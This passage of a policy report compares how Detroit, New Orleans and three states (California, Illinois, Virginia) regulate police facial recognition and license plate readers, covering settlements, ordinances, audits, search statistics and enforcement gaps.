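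5. A detective asked for an arrest warrant without including the still or disclosing how poor it was. A magistrate issued the warrant.
6. In January 2020 police arrested Williams at home in front of his wife and two daughters, and held him for 30 hours.

The lineup added no information about the thief, because the Shinola contractor could judge only whether Robert Williams looked like the person in the video, a comparison the software had already made. In New York, by contrast, the woman who wrongly picked Trevis Williams had seen the man she was describing.

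The detective who obtained the warrant was on leave when other officers questioned Williams. Three days later, the detective watched the recording of the interview, concluded that they had the wrong man and told the prosecutor, who dropped the case that month. Since seeing Williams on video was enough to clear him, police might have avoided the arrest by visiting him first.

Craig apologized in June 2020 and blamed "shoddy investigative work", according to ClickOnDetroit's *‘Shoddy investigative work’* (2020). Police had run the search before the 2019 policy existed. The policy would have prohibited it, since shoplifting is not on the list of permitted crimes, but did not require police to recheck warrants based on earlier matches. They arrested Williams almost four months after the policy took effect.

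Two other people sued Detroit over false matches. Michael Oliver's 2019 case involved the same detective, according to *Plaintiff’s First Amended Complaint* (2021). Oliver had tattoos covering both arms, unlike the suspect. In February 2023 police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking and held her for 11 hours.

Woodruff's case is the better test of the 2019 policy, which had been in force for more than three years by then. The policy permitted searches in robbery cases, so this one was probably allowed. Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2023), from late June, listed no searches that year that violated the policy. That figure may well have been correct, but it covered only searches, and the policy put few limits on what detectives did with a match afterwards.

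### What the city agreed to in 2024

The department tightened its rules in August 2023, soon after Woodruff sued. The Williams settlement took effect on June 28, 2024, and its terms are in the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024). Detroit paid Williams $300,000, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024). *It didn't make sense at all* (Michigan Public, 2024) reported that Williams and the ACLU did not get everything they had hoped for and that the police may still use the software.

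**Arrests.** Police may not arrest someone, or ask for a warrant, based on a facial recognition match alone or on a match plus a lineup. They also need independent, reliable evidence, such as DNA or phone location data. Two commanding officers must approve in writing.

**Lineups.** Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must confirm that reliable evidence other than the match points to the suspect. Only someone who saw the suspect in person may view the lineup, a rule that would have ruled out the Shinola contractor. The officer showing the photos must not know who the suspect is and must show them one at a time. The lineup can't include the photo that the software found, and officers can't tell the witness that they used facial recognition.

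**Disclosure.** Detectives must attach the lead report to any warrant request for the person it names. The report or an accompanying form must include the original still, any edits to it and anything that makes it less reliable, such as poor light. It must also include the number of other photos of the matched person in the database. If the software matched an old photo of a man but not five recent ones, for example, a magistrate would have reason to doubt the match.

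For four years, new detectives must learn how the software works and what both sets of rules require, and all sworn officers get yearly training on the rules. Detectives in precinct units that use the software also learn that studies have found it less accurate for people with darker skin.

Under the settlement, the police department's Civil Rights Division had to review, within 180 days, every case from February 2017 to August 10, 2023, in which a facial recognition match preceded an arrest or an arrest warrant. If only the match, or only the match and a lineup, supported the arrest, police had to notify the prosecutor.

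The federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. During that time, the city may not propose or make changes that weaken the new protections.

### From 139 searches to nine

Detroit police now run far fewer facial recognition searches. The 2020 and 2024 totals come from BridgeDetroit's April 2026 report, and the 2023 total from Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The other totals come from the Detroit Police Department's *Annual Report on Facial Recognition, 2021* (2022) and its *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025), which runs to December 28.

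| Year | Searches | Searches that produced a lead | Rules in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | 60% | 2019 policy |
| 2021 | 139 | 68% (95) | 2019 policy |
| 2023 | 100 | – | 2019 policy, tightened in August |
| 2024 | 28 | – | Settlement from June 28 |
| 2025 | 9 | 11% (1) | Settlement |

Biometric Update gives 136 facial recognition searches for 2021, but the Detroit Police Department's own figures add up to 139. The department ran no searches in the first six and a half weeks of 2026, according to its *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026).

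The department credits the settlement for the decline in searches. That is plausible, since a match is less useful to a detective who needs independent evidence before holding a lineup. But searches had already fallen by more than a quarter between 2021 and 2023, and the August 2023 revision probably contributed to the drop in 2024. Violent crime was also falling, but not nearly fast enough to explain a 91% decline in searches in two years. Non-fatal shootings, for instance, fell by 16% in 2023.

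The share of searches that produced a lead also fell sharply. Nine searches is a small sample, but the drop is probably too large to be due to chance. Analysts may have become more cautious about naming someone, or detectives may be saving the software for cases with poor images.

All nine searches in 2025 were for Black men, and 111 of the 115 searches in 2020 were for Black people. The three people known to have been falsely arrested in Detroit after a facial recognition match were also Black. In tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, most facial recognition algorithms misidentified darker-skinned people more often, although the gap was very small for the most accurate ones.

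Of the nine stills, one came from Project Green Light, seven from other security cameras, and one from evidence technicians. So Detroit's best-known camera program now supplies few of the images used for facial recognition, though police can still watch its live feeds.

These figures come from the department, which says they include searches that the state police run on its behalf. Excluding those searches would be an easy way to make the numbers look better. BridgeDetroit tried to check by asking the state police for their records, was quoted $1,000, and in April was still waiting for a response to a narrower request. Its report listed no false arrests after Woodruff's, which is encouraging, but there were so few searches that even the old rules might have produced none.

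### The audit of old cases

The audit was due around the end of 2024. A police spokesperson confirmed in April 2026 that the department had completed it but could not immediately summarize the findings. It is therefore unclear how many arrests lacked independent evidence, or whether police notified prosecutors about any of them. The settlement does not require the department to publish the results or to contact the people it arrested.

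The department also told BridgeDetroit that it had no data on how often facial recognition had led to an arrest or conviction. This is hard to reconcile with the audit, which required identifying every arrest that followed a match over more than six years, and with the department's 2021 annual report, which included a chart of cases with and without arrests.

### What a judge can and can't enforce

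If Detroit breaks the settlement, Williams can ask the judge to order the city to comply, and the city may have to pay his legal costs. Residents could not get these remedies under the 2019 policy, which the police enforced themselves, and probably cannot get them under the ordinance. The settlement also covers lineups and arrests, which a law about buying equipment would probably not cover.

But the judge acts only if a party files a motion, and the agreement does not appoint a monitor. Williams's lawyers would therefore have to learn of a violation first, perhaps from a defendant's attorney or the weekly reports. In New York, by contrast, an inspector general audits the police. Anyone else Detroit police wrongly arrest is not a party to the agreement and would probably have to file a new lawsuit.

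The settlement does not regulate Green Light's live feeds or Detroit's license plate readers. It also does not bind other Michigan police departments, which can use the same state system. Ramis Wadood, an ACLU attorney, told BridgeDetroit that similar problems were appearing in cities and counties across the state.

The court's power to enforce the settlement ends on June 28, 2028. The rules on searches and lineups will remain police policy after that, but the department can then ask the board to loosen them.

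## New Orleans: a facial recognition ordinance and a privately run camera network

New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in 2020 and allowed it again for serious crimes in 2022. In May 2025 the Washington Post revealed that Project NOLA, a nonprofit with its own cameras, had been sending live face matches to officers' phones for about two years. Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) calls New Orleans the first American city known to have a live facial recognition network.

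### The ban and its partial repeal

In November 2020 The Lens, a local news site, reported that the city had been using facial recognition despite years of denials, apparently without the police superintendent's knowledge. The next month the council banned facial recognition, predictive policing software, cell-site simulators (devices that imitate phone towers) and "characteristic tracking", which follows people or objects by traits such as clothing.

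An earlier draft would have required approval procedures and regular reports for every part of the city's surveillance system. The council removed those requirements, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*. New Orleans therefore banned certain tools but did not generally require the police to bring new ones to the council.

Killings then rose sharply, and the mayor, the police and a coalition of local businesses and groups pushed for a repeal. In July 2022 the council voted 4 to 2 to allow facial recognition and cell-site simulators. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the ordinance listed 39 crimes police could investigate this way. The bans on characteristic tracking and predictive policing stayed, according to The Times-Picayune (2022), as did a ban on using facial recognition as a "surveillance tool". For example, police could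 try to identify a robber from a still after the robbery, but not scan a street for faces.

Two weeks later the council unanimously added safeguards written by three members who had opposed the repeal. Their first version required a judge or magistrate commissioner to approve each facial recognition request. The council dropped that requirement after criminal court judges objected that nobody had explained to them how the technology worked, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). One resident asked why the council had legalized a technology the judges didn't understand.

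The final version requires police to report to a council committee every quarter on how many requests they made, whom they were looking for and whether they arrested anyone. It also bars facial recognition in investigations of abortion or consensual sex between adults.

### How an ordinary search works

The police said they had no facial recognition software of their own. They sent photos to the Louisiana fusion center, a data-sharing hub at state police headquarters, which ran the searches.

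The police policy on these requests took effect in October 2022. A later draft revision, the New Orleans Police Department's *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations* (2022), describes the process. The detective fills in a form that counts as a sworn statement. In it, the detective names the crime and certifies that other reasonable ways of identifying the person have failed. A lieutenant or higher-ranking officer approves the form in writing. As in New York, trained staff then compare any likely match with the photo by eye, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

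Under the draft, a match can't justify an arrest, even when a witness has also picked the person out of a lineup. Detroit accepted the same rule in its settlement with Robert Williams.

### Thirteen searches and no arrests

The quarterly reports gave the council unusually good information. Its consultant, AH Datalytics, reviewed the records from October 2022 through June 2023, and Verite News (2023) reported the results:

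| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Requests | 15 |
| Canceled or denied | 2 |
| Searches run | 13 |
| Searches that produced a match | 5 |
| Matches recorded as "bad" | 2 |
| Arrests of a person the software had matched | 0 |

A third match, in a homicide case, was probably wrong too, because police arrested a different man and noted that the person the software had found was not in the area at the time. The other two cases were still open. The request that police denied was for an identity fraud case, a use the policy did not allow, so the approval step had worked at least once.

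All 15 requests were for Black people, 14 of them men. Politico found much the same pattern in nearly a year of records, according to Crime and Justice News' *New Orleans Facial Recognition Called Ineffective, Racist*. Council member JP Morrell, who had voted against the repeal, called the police department's use of the system "wholly ineffective and pretty obviously racist."

The first part of that claim is hard to dispute. Checking the second would require comparing the race of suspects in similar cases where detectives had a usable photo but didn't ask for a search, and the records don't contain that information. Politico found no false arrests.

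The bigger problem is that these records covered only requests to the fusion center. Council members were reading about 13 searches while officers were getting face matches from a different system that was not in the reports.

### Project NOLA

Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, founded Project NOLA in 2009. The network has about 5,000 cameras on homes, businesses and churches, whose owners pay a fee to connect. About 200 of them can run facial recognition, mostly in the French Quarter and other central districts. Lagarde says the network added facial recognition in 2022, while the Post reported that police began relying on it in 2023.

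The cameras compare every passing face with a "hot list". Lagarde or another supervisor adds people wanted by police, using details from public alerts. Lagarde also adds people on his own initiative because he believes they are involved in serious crime. When the software finds a match, a computer voice alerts the staff. Until April 2025, an app also sent the alert and the location to city police officers who had signed up. Project NOLA keeps its video for 30 days, and staff can search it for earlier appearances of the same face.

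The size of the list is uncertain. ACLU (2025), summarizing the Post, described a watch list with tens of thousands of faces from police mugshots. Michigan Public reported that December that the hot lists had about 250 people. Lagarde may have shortened the list, or the larger figure may describe a database from which he picks names.

The alerts played a role in dozens of arrests, according to the Post's investigation. There seems to be no figure for how many alerts were wrong. That matters more for a live system than for an ordinary search, because a live system checks everyone who walks by. If 50,000 people pass the cameras in a day and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000, officers get five false alerts. Lagarde says busy days bring hundreds of hits. With 250 people on the lists, most of those hits would have to be repeat sightings or mistakes, and nobody outside Project NOLA can tell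 which.

Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick suspended the alerts in April 2025, while the Post was asking questions about them. She began with the district that includes the French Quarter and extended the suspension to the whole city a few weeks later, according to ASIS's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*. She said the arrangement might violate the ordinance and announced a review of how many officers had used the alerts and what arrests had followed. The department does not appear to have published the results.

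The suspension applied only to the city's own police. On May 16, ten men escaped from the New Orleans jail. According to Project NOLA's account in Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* (2025), the state police sent it the escapees' details at 10:35 a.m., and its cameras found two of them in the French Quarter within ten minutes. Police arrested one. Kirkpatrick cited the case as proof of the technology's value. The case also showed how little the suspension changed in practice, since state troopers also patrol New Orleans and a city ordinance doesn't bind them.

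### Why the ordinance did not stop it

The 2022 ordinance probably prohibited the alerts. Agaro (2025), writing for the privacy group EPIC, calls them a clear violation because the law limited facial recognition to searches in specific violent crime cases. But the ordinance's safeguards were designed for searches that a detective requests, and live alerts required no request.

| | Fusion center search | Project NOLA alert |
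|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A detective's request | A listed person passing a camera |
| Who chooses the person | The detective, with a supervisor's approval | Project NOLA |
| Who runs the software | The state | Project NOLA |
| What the council sees | A quarterly report | Nothing |

Project NOLA first installed the cameras, mostly on private property, and the city neither bought them nor signed a contract. An ordinance that required approval only for purchases would not have covered them. San Francisco's law also covers regular data-sharing agreements, but New Orleans had no agreement because each officer downloaded an app.

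The police did have some control over the cameras. According to *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026), an ACLU article, they had let Project NOLA install some of them on city property. The city could presumably have required the nonprofit to follow city rules as a condition of that permission.

Project NOLA chose which faces to search for and ran the software, so no lieutenant checked whether the crime was on the council's list. In Detroit's Project Green Light, by contrast, the police decide whether to run a face search, and the department's own policy applies.

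According to the ACLU's summary of the Post's findings, the police kept no records of the alerts, and officers rarely mentioned them in their reports. The council therefore had to rely on the department's own account of how much it used facial recognition, and defense lawyers could not challenge matches they did not know about.

The police later offered a legal reason for leaving Project NOLA out. Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher, filed complaints against officers who had emailed photos to the nonprofit. The department dismissed the complaints, saying that sending a photo was not a "use" of facial recognition. That seems inconsistent with the quarterly reports, which covered only photos that officers had sent to someone else to search.

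The draft police policy would partly fix this. It allows outside organizations to run searches only under a written agreement and requires officers to log requests to "any outside entity". These rules would cover an emailed photo, but it is less clear whether they would cover an unsolicited tip.

### The case for a private network

Jason Williams, the district attorney, had helped write the 2020 ban as a council member. *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* (French, 2025) quotes his defense of Project NOLA in the Post. Williams said that if Lagarde calls an officer to report a crime on a certain block, that is "no different than Miss Johnson looking out of her window".

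The comparison with Miss Johnson works for a call about a fight in progress, but she can't recognize 250 strangers, watch 200 corners at once or look up where each stranger was the previous week.

Lagarde argues that his network is more accountable than a government system because anyone who hosts a camera can unplug it. He says he asks police for a case number with every facial recognition request and, to protect people's privacy, doesn't want them to run searches themselves. He can change these limits whenever he likes. People put on the hot list by mistake have more at stake than the camera hosts, but they have no say in the list and no obvious way to find out they are on it.

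Police chief Kirkpatrick, whose officers had relied on a private system for two years, favors live facial recognition but wants the city to run it. "You cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise," she told NPR.

The ACLU opposes any live facial recognition system, whoever runs it. It cites the case of Randal Reid, a Georgia man whom police jailed for about a week after a Louisiana sheriff's office used facial recognition and misidentified him as a purse thief. That case involved a search of a still image, so it is weak evidence of how often live alerts are wrong. But an officer who gets an alert about someone walking past has much less time to check the match than detectives had in Reid's case before seeking a warrant.

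Private operation of the cameras also raises a constitutional concern, because the Fourth Amendment restricts the government and covers a private group's searches only if the group is acting as the government's agent. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that the arrangement looked like a "shell game" that could get around the usual protections.

### The attempt to legalize live alerts

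After the Post's story, council members Eugene Green and Oliver Thomas proposed an ordinance to allow live facial recognition. It would have covered missing people and 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching. The police could have built their own system or signed a contract with an outside operator such as Project NOLA, which would have put the arrangement in writing. The proposal barred using the data for immigration enforcement.

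Act 399, a state law in force since August 1, 2025, made that last promise doubtful. It makes it a felony for local officials to intentionally refuse a formal request for cooperation from federal immigration agencies. If the city held face data and ICE asked for it, an officer who obeyed the ordinance and refused might be committing a crime. At the time, a federal consent decree, a court-supervised agreement on police reform, still kept New Orleans police out of most immigration enforcement, but the city and the state were both trying to end the decree.

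Green said he trusted the police and the oversight already in place. Morrell planned to vote no because of the conflict with Act 399. Lagarde argued that the same conflict was a reason to hire him, because he would refuse to run immigration searches. The ACLU of Louisiana responded that ICE could subpoena his data.

The council postponed the vote several times, and Thomas withdrew the proposal in August 2025. His mayoral campaign said it needed more study, including of the new state law, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). The withdrawal kept the city from building a database that ICE could demand, but it left the private one without new rules.

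### What the suspension left running

Project NOLA itself imposed the next restriction on the police in September 2025, when it cut off their remote access to all its cameras after footage of a homicide scene reached the producers of a reality TV show. Officers could still view video, but only at a monitoring center, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans crime camera network limits police over video release policy*. Lagarde restored remote viewing after Kirkpatrick visited him on November 4, but the live face alerts stayed off, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended*.

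Lagarde may have had good reason to be angry about the video, but for about two months he, a private citizen, decided how the city's police could use 5,000 cameras. The council had no say in the cutoff or the return.

Emails that Wollenweber obtained show that officers were still sending Project NOLA photos of suspects in November 2025, seven months after the suspension. One email asked for video of a suspect wearing a particular bag before a robbery. Lagarde has also said he sends the police "unsolicited" tips when his cameras detect someone the police want. The suspension seems to have stopped the automatic alerts but not the officers' emails or Lagarde's tips. Wollenweber says the department never ordered officers to stop using the system.

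He also found serious security problems, including shared passwords and videos of suspects in online folders that anyone with the link could open. A city agency would have to answer to the council for such lapses, but Project NOLA answers mainly to a board made up mostly of Lagarde's family.

Stanley argued in April 2026 that the searches were presumably still going on, since nothing suggested they had stopped. That is a reasonable guess, but it is unconfirmed because the police had released no records from after November.

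### The position in late 2026

The council does not appear to have passed any new law on facial recognition, which leaves the 2022 ordinance in force. Project NOLA is still operating. *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*, a critical article in the magazine Current Affairs from August 2026, reports that Project NOLA's website advertises software that raises an alarm when a "known shoplifter or blacklisted person" approaches. The ordinance restricts the police but not shops that want such alerts for themselves.

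City leaders have been more careful with other technology. In August the council voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on police drones (*New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands*, 2026). On August 31 the city announced that, despite its budget crisis, it would not apply for a federal grant that pays for high-tech policing in return for help with deportations (Ludwig, 2026, *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No.”*). The current mayor, Helena Moreno, was one of the three council members who wrote the 2022 safeguards.

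No court appears to have ruled on whether the alerts broke the ordinance. A defendant police found through an alert would have a strong reason to raise the question, but would first have to learn of the alert.

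## State license plate reader laws in California, Illinois and Virginia

A city's ordinance does not bind the police in the next town, and New Orleans' did not bind state troopers, but a state law can bind them all. California, Illinois and Virginia have each passed a law on license plate readers, and much of the dispute in all three states is about data that leaves the state. California's law mainly limits who may receive the data, while Illinois' limits what recipients may use it for. Virginia's limits both and sets a deadline for deleting the data.

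### Why plate data has its own laws

A plate record is text, so police can search it far more easily than video, and the state's vehicle registry links each plate to an owner's name. The standard format also makes precise rules practical, because software can enforce them. A legislature can, for example, require police to delete every record after 21 days or to enter a case number before each search.

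The laws may cover more than the plate number. Virginia's definition includes images of the vehicle and its identifying characteristics (Falls Church News-Press, 2026).

Data sharing between police departments gives states another reason to regulate plate readers. A department on Flock's platform can share its camera records with agencies it chooses, with its whole state or with a national network. An officer elsewhere enters a plate number and a reason, and the software searches the records of every camera that officer's department can access. Departments had to share their own records to search the national network, so a small town that wanted to trace stolen cars could end up sharing data with police across the country.

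A search also creates an entry in the access log of each department whose camera data it covers. One county's log can therefore contain searches by hundreds of other agencies. Journalists and activists have used such logs to find many of the violations described below.

### California: who may receive the data

California passed its license plate reader law, SB 34, in 2015. The law sets no retention period for local police, so San Francisco could keep plate data for a year while San Diego kept it for 30 days. The Highway Patrol can keep data for up to 60 days, or longer if it is used as evidence, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 34* (2015).

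California's law also does not list the crimes for which police may search plate reader data. Each department writes and publishes its own policy on permitted uses. It must log searches and, under California Civil Code § 1798.90.51, maintain reasonable security. Before starting a program, it must let the public comment at a meeting, but the law does not require a council vote.

California's strictest rule bars a public agency from sharing plate data "except to another public agency, and only as otherwise permitted by law" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *License Plate Data Sharing Prompts California to Sue City*, 2025). Police and the state have argued for years about whether "public agency" includes police in other states.

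Escondido's city attorney said in 2022 that California's law allows sharing plate reader data with public agencies in other states, according to inewsource (2025). The attorney general and the law's sponsor disagreed, and Escondido later changed its practice. The attorney general has the better argument, because the statute defines a public agency as the state, its cities and counties, and their agencies, and "the state" in a California statute normally means California. This reading also makes practical sense because California can't control what police in Texas do with data once they have it.

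### Ten years of weak compliance

In February 2020 the California State Auditor published a review of the police in Fresno and Los Angeles and the sheriffs of Marin and Sacramento counties. The Los Angeles police had no plate reader policy, four years after the law began to require one. The other three agencies had incomplete policies. Los Angeles was storing 320 million images, and 99.9% of them showed vehicles that were not on a hot list when the camera recorded them.

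Civil liberties groups did much of the checking after that. The ACLU sued the Marin County sheriff over sharing plate data, and the case was settled. In 2023 such groups found that 71 California agencies had broken the law, according to The Markup (2025). Attorney General Rob Bonta then issued a bulletin stating that police may not share plate data with private entities, federal agencies or agencies in other states. In its *Response to the Office of the Attorney General's Information Bulletin* (2024), the ACLU of Northern California reported problems at dozens of agencies.

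In June 2025 The Markup reported that Los Angeles police and the sheriffs of San Diego and Orange counties had found another way around the law by running searches for ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). The searches appeared in a database that Oakland Privacy, an anti-surveillance group, had obtained and given to the news site CalMatters. The federal agents didn't need an account because a local officer could look up the plate for them. Blocking every outside account would not stop this, so someone also has to review the searches made by a department's own officers.

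Bonta sued the city of El Cajon, near San Diego, on October 3, 2025, accusing its police of sharing plate data with agencies in at least 26 other states and refusing to stop after the attorney general's office contacted them. CalMatters (2025) reported that the state was particularly worried about immigrants and women seeking reproductive care, whose data could reach places with very different laws. The case could let a court settle what "public agency" means, which a bulletin can't do because it is only the attorney general's opinion.

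Residents can also sue. Parking BOXX's *ALPR Policy Compliance Guide*, written for parking companies, puts the minimum damages at $2,500 per violation, plus legal fees. According to the guide, a California appeals court held in *Bartholomew v. Parking Concepts* in February 2026 that having no plate reader policy was enough to harm a driver, even without a data breach or misuse. The California Supreme Court declined to review the decision in May.

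The ruling could help people sue a police department that has no policy, such as the one in Los Angeles in 2020. It is less helpful to drivers whose city has a sound policy but doesn't follow it. They would have to find out that police in another state had seen the data, and the city is unlikely to tell drivers this.

California's legislature tried to tighten the law in 2025 with SB 274, which would have set a general 60-day retention limit. LegiScan's *CA SB274* records that the Senate approved the final version 28 to 6 in September. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on October 1, and the veto stood the following March. Newsom argued that police may not realize they need plate data until more than 60 days after a crime, especially in cold cases. This is true of some cases, but keeping records of every driver's movements to help solve them seriously intrudes on privacy.

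### Illinois: what the search is for

Illinois' 2023 law grew out of a 2020 act that put plate readers on expressways to help solve shootings and carjackings, according to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025). Capitol News Illinois explained that the 2023 law bars operators of plate readers from sharing data to enforce immigration or abortion laws. Before sharing data with police from another state, an Illinois agency must get a written promise that they won't use it for either purpose.

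The Illinois law sets no general retention period for local police, and it doesn't appear to include a fine or a right to sue. Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias, who had backed the law, did most of the enforcement in 2025. His office licenses drivers and issues license plates.

Giannoulias acted after a search in Texas. In May 2025 an officer at the Johnson County sheriff's office searched more than 83,000 Flock cameras across the country, including some in Illinois, for a woman and wrote in the reason for the search that she had had an abortion. Flock disputed that police had used its system to prosecute a woman seeking health care, according to ABC7 Chicago's *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out*. The sheriff said the woman's family feared for her safety. EFF later obtained records showing that officers had opened a death investigation over the fetus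 and asked prosecutors whether they could charge the woman. The family may well have been worried, but the investigation was not only about her safety.

In June Giannoulias ordered an audit of data sharing by 12 local police agencies, WAND reported. Twelve agencies are too few to show how many Illinois departments were breaking the law. In August the audit found that Flock itself had given CBP access to Illinois cameras under a pilot program, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias' Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law*. Giannoulias ordered the company to shut off the access.

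CBP's access may not have broken the 2023 law, though the announcement suggested it had. Giannoulias did not say the agency had been looking for immigration information, according to an Associated Press report carried by Capitol Fax (2025). Flock's spokesperson, Holly Beilin, told Illinois Times that CBP might have been investigating human trafficking or something else outside civil immigration enforcement. If so, the purpose may have been legal. However, Illinois police can't judge the purpose of a search if they don't know who is searching, and Giannoulias said that even Flock's leadership had been unaware of the pilot.

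A few weeks later the auditors found that police in Forest Park, a Chicago suburb, had shared plate data with CBP through a Motorola system. The state told Motorola to help the department turn off the sharing, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias' Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*. Cities that replace Flock with a competitor should check the new system's sharing settings too.

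### Virginia: a list of uses and a deadline

Virginia's law took effect on July 1, 2025, and is much more detailed than the other two. Its text, Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies*, allows police to use plate readers only in these situations:

- to investigate a suspected violation of state law or a local ordinance, if there is reasonable suspicion that a crime was committed
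- to investigate a case of a missing or endangered person, or human trafficking
- to receive alerts about such people, wanted people, stolen cars and stolen plates

Police must delete plate data after 21 days unless it is part of an ongoing investigation or court case. The log entry for each search has to show the user, the time, the specific purpose and the case or call number. Police keep these entries for two years. An auditor reviewing a search three months later can therefore see the officer's stated reason for it, but usually can't see what it returned.

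An alert on its own doesn't justify stopping a car. The officer must first check that the plate or vehicle matches the database entry, or have an independent reason for suspicion. Departments have to audit their use of the system at least every 30 days.

The law has stronger consequences for violations than most surveillance laws do. Anyone who "willfully and intentionally" searches for a prohibited purpose or shares data illegally commits a misdemeanor, punishable by up to 12 months in jail. Prosecutors also can't use evidence that police obtained by breaking the main rules. The statute has no exception for officers who acted in good faith, although such an exception has saved many convictions in Fourth Amendment cases.

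Virginia's evidence rule restricts only "the Commonwealth", meaning the state's own prosecutors. If Virginia police illegally give a driver's location to officers in another state, the law does not stop a court there from admitting it as evidence. The law also gives drivers no right to sue.

### The first results from Virginia

The State Crime Commission, which advises Virginia's legislature, has surveyed police departments twice. Cline (2026), in *Virginia localities rethink use of license plate readers amid privacy concerns*, compared the results:

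| Survey finding | First survey (January 2026) | Second survey (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies that responded | 70% | Nearly all |
| No plate reader policy | 26 | 6 |
| Kept data for more than 21 days | 33 | 7 |
| Continuously shared data with agencies in other states | 20 | 4 |

The improvement is probably real, since the number of problems fell even though more agencies answered. But the answers came from the departments themselves, and the commission's staff couldn't determine whether the departments were fully complying. A department that had forgotten about a sharing setting might honestly report that it had none. Dana Schrad, head of the state's association of police chiefs, said some agencies had been unsure whether Flock had switched off the feature for them when the law took effect.

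The WHRO article *Virginia police search vehicle surveillance data 24/7. 'Why?' isn't always clear* (2026) analyzed 200,000 license plate reader searches by nearly 150 agencies from July to October 2025. According to the records, Virginia police shared data with 800 agencies outside the state. This is consistent with the first survey, because each of the 20 departments that still allowed outside access could have opened its cameras to hundreds of other agencies.

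Officers gave reasons such as "suspect" or "suspicious vehicle" for more than 1,800 searches. One deputy in Northampton County ran over 500 of these, covering more than 100 plates. Sheriff David Doughty conceded that the wording was too general but said the searches were legitimate, because the deputy worked on drug cases and was checking cars that kept visiting certain houses. The sheriff's office audits searches every month, as the law requires, but had not referred any deputy for a violation.

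Such records are hard to interpret. On the day the law took effect, Norfolk police went to help a driver who had run out of gas. The driver, who was wanted on a warrant, sped off and hit an officer. Police ran nearly 900 searches for the car, giving reasons that included "assault on LEO" (law enforcement officer), "stolen", "NPD" and "123". The chase was clearly legitimate, but an officer tracking a former partner could have entered "123" too. Most of the searches also looked back 30 days, though under the new law there should have been no data from the oldest nine days.

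Brad Lehmann, a criminal justice professor, told WHRO that vague entries might come from poor training or officers taking shortcuts with paperwork. That is likely in most cases, but vague entries still defeat the purpose of the log, and the statute requires officers to enter the specific reason for a search before they run it.

Since April 2026, every department has also had to send the state police a yearly report on its searches, the stops that followed alerts and any misuse it found. Virginia State Police's *Automated License Plate Reader Reporting Requirements* (2026) combines these figures with crime and traffic stop data. The combined data could eventually show whether alerts lead police to stop some groups of drivers more often than others, but it won't reveal misuse that a department has missed.

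### Twenty incidents, two charges

About 20 reported incidents of unauthorized use in Virginia had led to only two criminal charges by November 2026. All Virginia News' *Virginia Crime Commission backs letting police share license plate reader data* (2026), summarizing the Daily Press, reports instead that 20 agencies admitted illegal sharing since January. It adds that more than half of the violations appeared to involve police helping federal or out-of-state officers with criminal cases.

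After a shooting at Old Dominion University, a Smithfield officer gave Flock data to the FBI without waiting for a court order. The local prosecutor declined to charge the officer.

Anton Bell, a prosecutor on the commission, argued that lawmakers had wanted to stop officers from stalking people, not from helping the FBI in an emergency. On November 10 the commission unanimously backed an exception for imminent threats of bodily harm. It also voted to recommend decertifying officers who break the sharing rules, which would bar them from police work, and making agencies pay $5,000 for each record they share illegally.

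The fine could change behavior more than the criminal penalty has. Prosecutors have to show that an individual broke the law on purpose, which is hard when the violation happened because a department left the wrong setting on. A fine on the agency would give the chief a reason to check the settings, since 100 records would cost the agency $500,000.

The emergency exception is reasonable for cases like the university shooting, but Senator Scott Surovell pointed out that it can be hard to decide what counts as an emergency. If officers make that decision alone and don't have to report it afterwards, their judgment is a driver's only protection. Some approval ordinances therefore require a written report after emergency use.

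Senators Sturtevant and Aird plan bills to ban plate readers altogether in 2027, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia lawmakers push statewide ban on license plate readers* (2026). The commission did not recommend a ban, Virginia Mercury reported. Its recommendations go to the General Assembly in January.

### One search under each state's law

The main provisions of the three laws compare as follows:

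| | California | Illinois | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention period for local police | No statewide limit | No statewide limit | 21 days, longer for active cases |
| Permitted uses | Set by each department's policy | No general list | Listed in the statute |
| Sharing outside the state | Banned, according to the attorney general | Allowed, but not for immigration or abortion enforcement | Generally requires a court order or subpoena |
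| Reporting | Published policy | None in the 2023 law | Published policy and yearly report |
| Remedy | Lawsuit for at least $2,500 | Orders from state officials | Criminal charges; loss of evidence |
| Main enforcers | Attorney general and residents | Secretary of state and attorney general | Local prosecutors |

Suppose a deputy in Texas searches the national license plate reader network for a plate and enters "immigration" as the reason. Cameras in three cities, one each in California, Illinois and Virginia, recorded the car ten days ago, and all three cities let the deputy search their data.

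**California.** The city has broken the state's sharing rule, at least as the attorney general reads it, because the deputy doesn't work for a California agency. The rule applies whatever the deputy's reason for wanting the data, even if it was to find a murderer.

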